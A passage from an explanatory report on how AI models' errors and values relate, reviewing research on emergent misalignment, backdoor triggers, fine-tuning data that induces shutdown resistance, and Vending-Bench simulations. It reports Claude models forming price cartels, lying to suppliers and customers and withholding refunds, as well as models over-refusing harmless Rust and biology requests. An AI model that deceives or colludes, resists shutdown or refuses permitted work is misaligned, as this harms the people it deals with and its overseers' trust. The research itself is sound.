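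Free answers are closer to ordinary use than forced choices, but the profile depends on the judge that scores them. Here the judge, Claude 4 Opus, was also one of the twelve models being scored, and the scoring prompt told it which model wrote each answer. Judges can also disagree. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules of conduct, any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time.

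### Values vary by company

Zhang and colleagues tested five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For many of the 26 value categories, the counts differed clearly by company. Claude models more often showed "ethical responsibility", OpenAI models efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok "emotional depth". The researchers also calculated how likely one model was to show a value when another model did. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet matched moderately well, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly matched. Some other values varied between models but not clearly by company. On business effectiveness, for example, some models' counts were 4.5 times as high as others'.

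This is reasonable evidence that values are more alike within a company than across companies, but it isn't enough to tell how much more. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had more than one model in the comparison, and the published comparisons cover only a few selected pairs. The profiles also come from 43,960 scenarios selected because the models disagreed on them, which makes the models look less alike than they are. In a broader set of 300,000 scenarios, all written to force a conflict, roughly a quarter produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

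Some of the differences may have little to do with the models' values. Claude 4 Opus flatly refused far more requests about biology than about other subjects because Anthropic ran an additional safety filter on it, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Several larger models declined to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust, apparently because the feature involved is called "unsafe". A profile would record this as caution, although the models may have misunderstood the request.

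Models from one company also disagree with one another. OpenAI trained all five of its models to follow the same published document, the Model Spec, yet they diverged sharply on 26,295 scenarios. In a sample of these, the judges found fault with all five answers 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for scenarios chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to the document. For instance, models should assume that users mean well under one rule but withhold dangerous information under others. Models with the same written rules therefore don't necessarily behave alike when those rules conflict.

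The *Deep Value Benchmark* of Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) also found more agreement within companies, on a different kind of task. A model sees a series of choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The model must then predict which agent the user would choose if the one that avoids harm gave few updates and the other gave frequent ones. It can follow the deeper value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (frequent updates). Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average.

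On average, pairs of models gave the same answer to 74% of the questions. Pairs from the same developer agreed on 76.8%, and pairs from different developers agreed on 72.2%. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated the difference at 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 6.8) after adjusting for some models agreeing more with every other model. Only 12 of the 36 pairs shared a developer, and ten of those were pairs of OpenAI models, so the result is largely about OpenAI.

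Raw agreement on values, like agreement on errors, has to be compared with chance. Two unrelated models that each follow the value 30% of the time will agree on 58% of questions (0.3² + 0.7²). Based on each model's published rate, chance agreement is about 60% for pairs from the same developer and 57% for other pairs. That difference accounts for more than half of the 4.6-point gap in raw agreement. Adjusted for chance in the same way as CAPA, the scores are about 0.42 for same-developer pairs and 0.35 for the rest.

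The benchmark also gives only indirect evidence of the models' values, because the models were predicting what a user would choose. A model can predict that someone will put tradition first without favouring tradition. If the answer that follows the value counts as correct, the benchmark measures shared errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that expecting that answer isn't always reasonable, since the user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well.

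### Preferences and capability

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 18 open and 5 proprietary models over 500 outcomes. The more accurate two models were on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the more similar their utilities tended to be. Among models with similar scores, utilities varied less when the scores were high. Most models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals also clustered together. The researchers suspect that pretraining on overlapping data is the cause, but they did not test this by varying the data.

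Measurement noise may account for part of this convergence. In the same study, less capable models had weaker preferences and were more likely to go round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. Noisy profiles look different from one another even if the underlying preferences are identical. If the noise in two profiles is independent, then

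observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a profile that comes from stable preferences. Two models with exactly the same preferences would show a correlation of 0.5 if both reliabilities were 0.5, and 0.95 if both were 0.95. Their profiles would seem to converge as the models improved, although what they favoured had not changed. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities directly, without correcting for this. It would be worth doing, because a real convergence in values and a fall in noise have different implications for a panel of models.

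Convergence in these profiles is compatible with the differences between companies that Zhang and colleagues found. If some of the 500 outcomes are plainly good and others plainly bad, most competent models will rank them in much the same order. In the stress test, models mostly had to choose between two good things. Two models could agree that honesty and kindness are good and still differ over whether to tell a nervous client that the plan won't work. When one model reviews another's work, differences over such choices probably matter more than differences over what is good.

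### Similar answers to open-ended requests

If models with different training had very different tendencies, their answers to creative requests should differ too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) had 25 models write 50 answers to each of 100 requests with no single right answer, such as a motto for a social media page. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. For each pair of models, the average similarity between their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

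These similarities were not closely tied to which company made the models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in a description of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the causes, but suggested shared data pipelines or training on text written by other models as possible causes.

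The average similarity scores across models, 0.71 to 0.82, are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for randomly paired answers. However, those random pairs mostly answer different requests, and the researchers caution that the figure only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they picked pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. The lowest averages across models are therefore about as high as the typical similarity between two answers that give different ideas in response to the same request.

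Some similarity remains after this correction. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it doesn't show how alike different models are. Counting ideas gives more direct evidence. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river.

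Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, since "time is a river" is among the oldest metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. They also found that rewording the request made the models' answers more varied by their measures, so the similarity is partly a default that a prompt can change.

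None of this is strong evidence about values. A fondness for rivers is a stable tendency, but a developer can infer little from it about whether a model will report a security hole. At most, the study suggests that models from different companies share habits that can't be detected with exams.

### Company and capability as common causes

Released models look more alike in both their errors and their values when they come from the same company, and also when they are more capable. A company chooses both the text its models learn from and the rules they are trained to follow, and these choices could cause both similarities even if errors and values had no effect on each other. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that different errors cause different values, or that changing one will change the other.

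In an invented example, four models from two companies each take a ten-question exam, then face ten dilemmas that require choosing between candour and tact.

| Model | Pretraining text | Rules of conduct | Exam questions failed | Dilemmas in which it chooses candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Company A's | Company A's | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 8 |
| A2 | Company A's | Company A's | 1, 2, 4 | 1 to 9 |
| B1 | Company B's | Company B's | 7, 8, 9 | 1 and 2 |
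| B2 | Company B's | Company B's | 7, 8, 10 | 1 to 3 |

Models from the same company share two of their three failures and agree on nine of the ten dilemmas, while models from different companies share no failures and agree on three to five. Across the six pairs, shared errors and shared values are almost perfectly correlated.

Suppose that the pretraining text alone determines which questions a model fails, and the rules alone determine how it handles the dilemmas. If company A retrained A2 on company B's text but kept its own rules, A2 would start failing questions such as 7 and 8 but keep its values, still agreeing with A1 on nine dilemmas. If the text instead determines both, the same retraining would give A2 company B's values as well as its errors. The table is the same in both cases, so no analysis of these four models could show which one is true.

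Differences in capability can mislead in the same way. Strong models may get the same few hard questions wrong, and their preferences are also less noisy. Pairs of strong models would then look similar in both their errors and their values, while pairs of weak models would look similar in neither, even if errors and values were unconnected.

The lack of a correlation would not show that errors and values are separable either. A company might fine-tune every release until it gave approved answers to the same dilemmas. If new pretraining data had changed the model's values and later training had changed them back, outsiders would see different errors and the same values, and would wrongly conclude that the new data had not affected the model's values.

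A study of released models could still rule out the simplest explanations. It would compare models from the same company with about the same accuracy, and check whether pairs with more similar errors also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues nearly had the necessary data. They had exam scores and utilities for their models, but would also need to compare which questions each pair got wrong. Pairs matched on company and accuracy are scarce. The twelve models in the stress test form 66 pairs, but only 20 of those pairs are from the same company, and all 20 are from Anthropic or OpenAI. Pairs that include the same model also aren't independent observations.

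Even a clear link between errors and values among one company's models could come from some other difference between the models, such as a new dataset introduced at the same time as new rules. Only experiments that change one part of a training recipe at a time can rule this out.

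## How fine-tuning on a narrow skill can change values

Fine-tuning experiments can change one part of training at a time. Researchers take one finished model, train copies of it on different small datasets, and ask every copy the same questions. The copies have the same architecture, pretraining and developer, so if their answers differ consistently, the fine-tuning data must be the cause.

### Insecure code

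In *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that gave the effect its name, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack, and didn't mention the hole. The researchers removed comments and telltale variable names, and all the examples were about programming.

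They then asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, including what it would do as ruler of the world and what a bored user might try. A second model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humanity, and others gave the user dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 6% figure is a better guide to how far the change spread, because researchers can select questions that show an effect most strongly.

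The effect was less common in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B than in GPT-4o, and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates as high as 50%.

Two control datasets narrow down the cause. The first replaced the insecure code with secure code, and the copy trained on it stayed aligned, so programming data alone doesn't produce the effect. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it and gave an acceptable reason, such as a class on computer security. The copy trained on this "educational" data gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

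The educational control is important for separating competence from values. Both copies learned to write the same insecure code, but only one copy's values changed, so learning to write the code is not enough to change a model's values. The difference was the user's request, which determined whether writing insecure code betrayed the user or helped them. Showing that the two copies also had the same competence would require comparing which programming tasks each one got wrong.

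The insecure-code model had not simply lost its safety training either. Betley, Tan and colleagues compared it with a "jailbroken" copy, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model usually refused such requests, while the jailbroken copy complied far more often. But the insecure-code model was much more likely to give harmful answers when the user had not asked for them.

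In another experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A values questionnaire that didn't contain the phrase would not detect the change.

### Old names for birds

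Harmless data can have similar effects, not just harmful data like insecure code. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a species of bird with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*, a work of the 1830s. Ornithologists have since replaced those names. The model then often answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Asked about recent inventions, for example, it might name the electric telegraph. Copies trained on modern bird names didn't do this.

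Getting the date wrong is a failure of competence, but a model that answers like someone from the 1830s may also share such a person's values, such as their views on who should be allowed to vote. Another dataset in the same paper had a clearer effect on values. It contained 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which was harmful or identified him by itself. The model trained on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

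The researchers also found a case where training a model on good conduct led it to adopt harmful goals. They trained the model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film, even though the training examples had never shown those goals.

A reviewer who checked these datasets one example at a time would find nothing to object to. Reading the whole bird list might reveal that the names were old, but it would still be hard to predict from this that the model would be vague about electricity. The effects weren't always stable, though, and some failed to appear when the researchers repeated the training.

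### Ordinary data

A developer who wants competence diversity would train on data that teaches a useful skill, such as code review, rather than on archaic bird names, so it matters whether useful data has side effects too.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the first warning in a 2024 conference paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. After training on one collection, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second collection, Dolly, had similar effects.

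These models are from 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse. The result is also a narrower change than emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests more often, as the jailbroken copy of GPT-4o did, but this doesn't mean that they had begun to favour harm. It is still a value shift, because they became less likely to refuse such requests.

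Much stronger evidence comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, and the University of California, Berkeley. They assembled 6,575 datasets that look like routine fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Five earlier papers, including the two by Betley's groups, had reported a total of 90 such datasets.

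Each dataset has about 150 requests with answers and raises the rate of one of eight behaviours. Four of these concern safety: recommending self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The others are a 19th-century persona, signs of distress, a preference for academia, and sympathy for the Trisolarans, the alien invaders in a science-fiction novel. The researchers found between 517 datasets (for drunk driving) and 1,279 (for distress) per behaviour.

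One of the distress datasets consists of everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. An AI judge rated this dataset as natural as Tulu 3, a real fine-tuning dataset that the researchers used for comparison. Many other datasets in the collection also matched Tulu 3, while Betley's insecure code scored far lower.

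The effects are often small. To qualify, a dataset had to raise the rate of the behaviour above the 95% interval for the original model's rate, and at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers had to show the behaviour. That is a low threshold for calling something a change in values. The second-stage judge also graded stored answers from the same training run that had led to the dataset's selection, so some datasets may have qualified by chance. Ye and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned on some of the datasets again, the side effect didn't return.

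But luck can't explain most of the collection, because the effects carried over to other models. The researchers built every dataset using one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then fine-tuned three larger Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the same datasets. They counted a dataset as transferring to a model if it raised the behaviour significantly above that model's starting rate. 72% of the datasets transferred to all five models. More than 90% transferred to the Llama models, and 82% to Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times the size of Qwen3-1.7B.

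| Datasets | Share that transferred to all five models |
|---|---|
| All | 72% |
| 19th-century persona | 85% |
| Encouraging drunk driving | 55% |
| Effect that AI auditors predicted correctly | 84% |
| Effect that no AI auditor predicted | 53% |

If the transfers had been coincidences, hardly any dataset's effects would have transferred five times in a row. The effects therefore come largely from the data rather than from a quirk of Qwen3-1.7B. If a developer fine-tuned three different models on the same dataset to teach them a skill, a side effect in one would probably appear in the other two.

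Some of the transfer may come from fine-tuning on almost any data, with little dependence on the particular dataset. Most of the datasets induced more than one behaviour, and of the 64 that the researchers examined closely, 67% made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that the original model tended to answer questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with them. This seems similar to what Qi's group found. Running the same tests after fine-tuning on random samples of ordinary data would show how much of the transfer arises this way.

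The collection also can't show how often ordinary data changes a model's values. The researchers searched for datasets with side effects, so their 6,575 successes mean that such datasets are easy to find if you look for them. A developer who picks data for its usefulness may seldom choose one. The datasets are also synthetic and tiny compared with the mixtures that companies train on, where thousands of unrelated examples might outweigh the effect of any 150. All the tests used a single question and answer, so they don't show what the models would do over a long task.

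### Can anyone see it coming?

Ye and colleagues tested whether 25 machine-learning researchers could predict such side effects from the data alone. Each researcher saw a series of datasets and, for each one, chose from the list of eight behaviours the one they expected training to induce. After the study dropped four participants who failed an easy test question, 168 predictions about 64 datasets remained.

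The participants were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Random guessing among the eight options would have scored 50%, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if the dataset induced that behaviour at all, even if they had built it to produce a different one. They adopted this rule after finding that many datasets induced several behaviours.

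The generous rule makes the scores hard to interpret. Because 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, a participant who always ticked "resisting shutdown" would have scored about 67% and beaten the experts. This explains part of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead, since it usually answered "resisting shutdown" when it missed the intended behaviour.

Under the original rule, which accepts only the intended behaviour, chance is 12.5% and no fixed answer can beat it.

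| | Any behaviour the dataset induces | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The main finding holds under the stricter scores, which are more informative. The researchers did slightly better than chance, with about 35 correct predictions when guessing would have produced 21. The frontier model did far better than the researchers. Larger language models weren't always better forecasters than smaller ones, so the ability may not simply grow with general capability.

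The participants might have done better with more time. They saw ten examples from each dataset unless they asked for the rest, which they did in 35% of trials, and they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each. But the hardest datasets were the most natural-looking ones, which most real training data will resemble. Among datasets that AI auditors found equally surprising, participants scored 22 points above chance on the least natural and only 7 points above chance on the most natural.

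In other respects the test was easier than the task a developer faces. Participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and had a list of eight to choose from, whereas a developer has no list and most candidate datasets may be harmless. When the researchers gave an AI auditor four guesses and no list, none of its guesses matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets. The bigger gap is that the test can't measure false alarms, because every dataset in the collection has a side effect. A tool that always predicted one would look excellent on this test but be useless for screening ordinary data.

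So these shifts are partly predictable. A frontier model asked about a dataset before training would catch some that a human reviewer would miss, but if either found no problems, that would be poor evidence that the dataset is safe.

### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

At least one company has found such an effect in a model it had already released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that some of the training for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, focused on business skills and on resisting other AI agents that try to cheat or exploit the model. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

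The public evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by the start-up Andon Labs. In this simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and deal with customers. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

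Opus 4.7 did well for an AI model but behaved badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The testers found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it.

Opus 4.8 also made much less money. The table shows final balances at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts.

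| | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the loss to Opus 4.8 being more susceptible to scammers and less able to negotiate good deals. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

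Andon Labs also hypothesizes that Opus 4.8 did worse on Max effort than on High because it kept losing details from the record of its work, an explanation that involves no change in business training. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record outgrows that limit, the software compacts it by replacing the older parts with a summary, which leaves out details. On Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) as on High and needed more than twice as many compactions.

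That would explain why more effort hurt Opus 4.8, but not the whole gap between the two models. Opus 4.8 on High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 on Max, so comparing those settings roughly controls for how much they wrote. Opus 4.7 still finished $5,150 ahead, with $10,937 against $5,787. The gap was $7,945 when both models ran on Max, so the extra tokens account for about $2,800 of it. These figures are rough, with five runs per model, but a missing skill is still the more likely cause of most of the difference.

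Some of the failures have nothing to do with scruples. Opus 4.8 often left its vending machine mostly empty. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete for the same customers, it priced a Coke well above its rivals and kept the price up after sales had stopped. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run. An honest trader can still keep a machine full and refuse to wire money to a fraudster. Negotiation is less clear, because lying about a cheaper offer from a rival supplier is an effective way to get a discount. Some of the model's apparent loss of skill at negotiating could therefore be due to new honesty.

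The year-end balance doesn't measure competence alone, because a model that refuses to pay refunds will end the year with more money than an equally skilled one that pays them. To measure competence and honesty separately, a tester would have to score the model's performance on tasks where lying brings no advantage, and score its honesty in a different test.

Even so, this case is closer than the laboratory studies to what a panel's developer would face. Anthropic trained for a useful skill, and the training affected both what the model got wrong and how it treated other parties. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 make different mistakes in the same job, but one of them is also more inclined to lie. The effect appeared in a finished product, after Anthropic's other training for good behavior, whereas the laboratory models had no further training after the narrow data to correct them.

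Outsiders have to trust Anthropic on the causal claim, because its two-paragraph account doesn't describe the experiment behind it. The public comparison is between two releases, which may differ in many other ways. Anthropic also removed the business training and the adversarial training together, so outsiders can't tell which encouraged the dishonesty. A model that practises against cheats could learn to be wary of them, to cheat back, or both. Anthropic claims only that the training contributed, and there may well have been other causes, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview behaved in similar ways.

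It is also unclear how deep the improvement in Opus 4.8 went. Andon Labs observed that when the model declined to do something unethical, its reasoning usually focused on the risk of bad consequences, such as another agent reporting it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often reasoned that the act was wrong. Opus 4.8 also often recognized that it was in a simulation, and sometimes considered what penalties the designers might have built in. If the risk of a penalty kept it honest, it might be less honest where nobody could report it, for example as a reviewer whose findings nobody checks.

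### Later Claude models on the same test

If business training were the only source of both the skill and the dishonesty, later models should gain or lose both together. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did not fit that pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls it a partial step back in alignment from Opus 4.8. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Yet it made less money than Opus 4.7 at every effort level, and in the Arena it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

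In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The difference is suggestive, but if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. However, Andon Labs found that the share of its emails devoted to coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

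Fable 5's reasoning was stranger than its behavior. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than how much harm it does. A single benchmark can't establish that, and the model may have lapsed because it knew it was in a simulation.

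Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, regained the business skill. TechFeed reports that it finished five solo runs with an average balance of $11,181.87, the highest on the leaderboard and about $245 more than Opus 4.7's. In the Arena, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

The misconduct also returned in Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' findings that the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. It then broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, and in one run it reasoned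 that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty.

GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so a model can succeed on this test without being stingy with refunds. This is mild evidence that business skill and misconduct are separable in principle, but not evidence that they are separable in practice. After removing the old business training, Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business ability while keeping the model's conduct ethical. If Opus 5 had such training, the training restored the skill but failed to keep the model's conduct ethical. Otherwise, the skill and the misconduct returned for some other reason.

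Anthropic's broader tests of the same models gave different results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, rates that model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit, in which another AI model probes it in about 3,200 simulated sessions. The audit found a large reduction in deception of users.

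Both results can be right because the audit averages over some 1,600 scenarios, from requests for help with weapons to routine office work, while in Vending-Bench a model competes for money and might cheat suppliers, customers and rivals. A model can become more honest with its users on average and still lie to a supplier on their behalf. Its overall score could therefore improve even as it behaves worse in one kind of work, so a developer who trains a model for a skill needs to test its values in the work where it will use that skill.

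## How pretraining data, architecture and training objective affect values

The fine-tuning datasets described so far are tiny compared with the text used in pretraining. A developer who wants different errors may need larger changes, since image classifiers' errors diverged most when developers changed the dataset or the objective. Few experiments have made such changes to language models and then measured their values, partly because of the cost. In the best-controlled one, which varied pretraining text, each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

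### Text about AI in the pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus contains a good deal about AI, from films about murderous robots to research papers on how a model might deceive its makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this material affects what a model does when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what they read about AI:

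- ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to contain about AI
- the same text without most documents about AI, which a list of keywords had flagged (about 9% of the pretraining text)
- ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave
- ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high

The synthetic documents imitated news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. In the good-conduct version, the AI often considers the harmful option before rejecting it.

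Each of the 4,174 test questions offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had other language models write matching synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 had none. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

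| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to no preference, as is the 51% after extra examples of bad conduct. That increase also did not appear on the questions without matching documents. The examples of good conduct had a much larger effect. Reading 2,800 documents about a question is close to being taught the answer, but the low rate of misaligned choices on the other questions rules out simple memorization. Those questions are not very different from the first set, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both from texts about AI safety.

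The difference persisted after later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning on instructions and human-style preferences, then asked the questions again with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on extra examples of good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra examples of bad conduct also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. If so, a developer can't infer a finished model's values from the tone of its pretraining text.

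The researchers got most of the benefit without retraining the model from scratch. When they added the good-conduct documents only in the last 1% or so of base-model training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they included the documents throughout.

The model's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but some scores fell further. With the documents included throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning, while scores on following instructions stayed at 62%. A developer who added the documents only to change a model's values would therefore probably change some of its errors too. Each variant had a single training run,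 so some of these differences may be chance. The models are public, so anyone could check which questions each one gets wrong.

Two further experiments tested how firmly the values held. In the first, the researchers trained the finished models on another 1.9 million conversations, a mix of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rate of misaligned choices barely changed in any model. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add a skill late in training, but Ye and colleagues found side effects in thousands of small datasets.

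In the second, they fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four variants showed emergent misalignment, and none consistently resisted it better than the others. After fine-tuning on the risky financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs proposed absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. That pretraining changed the model's default behavior but did not protect it against later fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

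### Models that have read only old books

Text about AI is a small part of a pretraining corpus, but a few groups have changed nearly the whole corpus by training models only on historical writing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one of the largest such models, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents the smaller TypewriterLM, trained on books and records from 1700 to 1913. These models should differ from modern ones in both knowledge and outlook, so they are a natural test of whether one can change without the other.

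Researchers have measured the knowledge fairly well. Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. Talkie gave both the right year and a correct account for 34.5% of events before its cutoff. For later events, it never got both right, and it gave a correct account of only 0.9%. TypewriterLM knew much less, at 6.2% of events before 1913.

The models' reasoning also depends on the language of the question. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed the scenes that needed modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite part of the rest in prose typical of about 1800.

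| Model | Modern English | Prose of about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie (to 1930) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (to 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (to 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The rewriting made the test harder for the modern models and easier for two of the historical ones. Talkie's score changed too little to distinguish from chance. These average scores don't show whether the models fail on different questions within either version of the test, though the pattern resembles the negative covariance in difficulty that makes shared failures rarer than chance. The historical models are also too weak to add much to a panel. In modern English, Talkie scores 15 points below a modern model less than a third of its size.

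The evidence about outlook is more limited. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete 12 sentences adapted from old opinion surveys, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. In the chosen completions, the death penalty for murder and spanking a misbehaving child were justifiable, and interracial marriage would be unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". For each sentence, the researchers sampled many completions and kept one, preferring the most common position. They also rejected completions that were unclear or too hard to guess, so the chosen ones are examples rather than a profile of Talkie's values.

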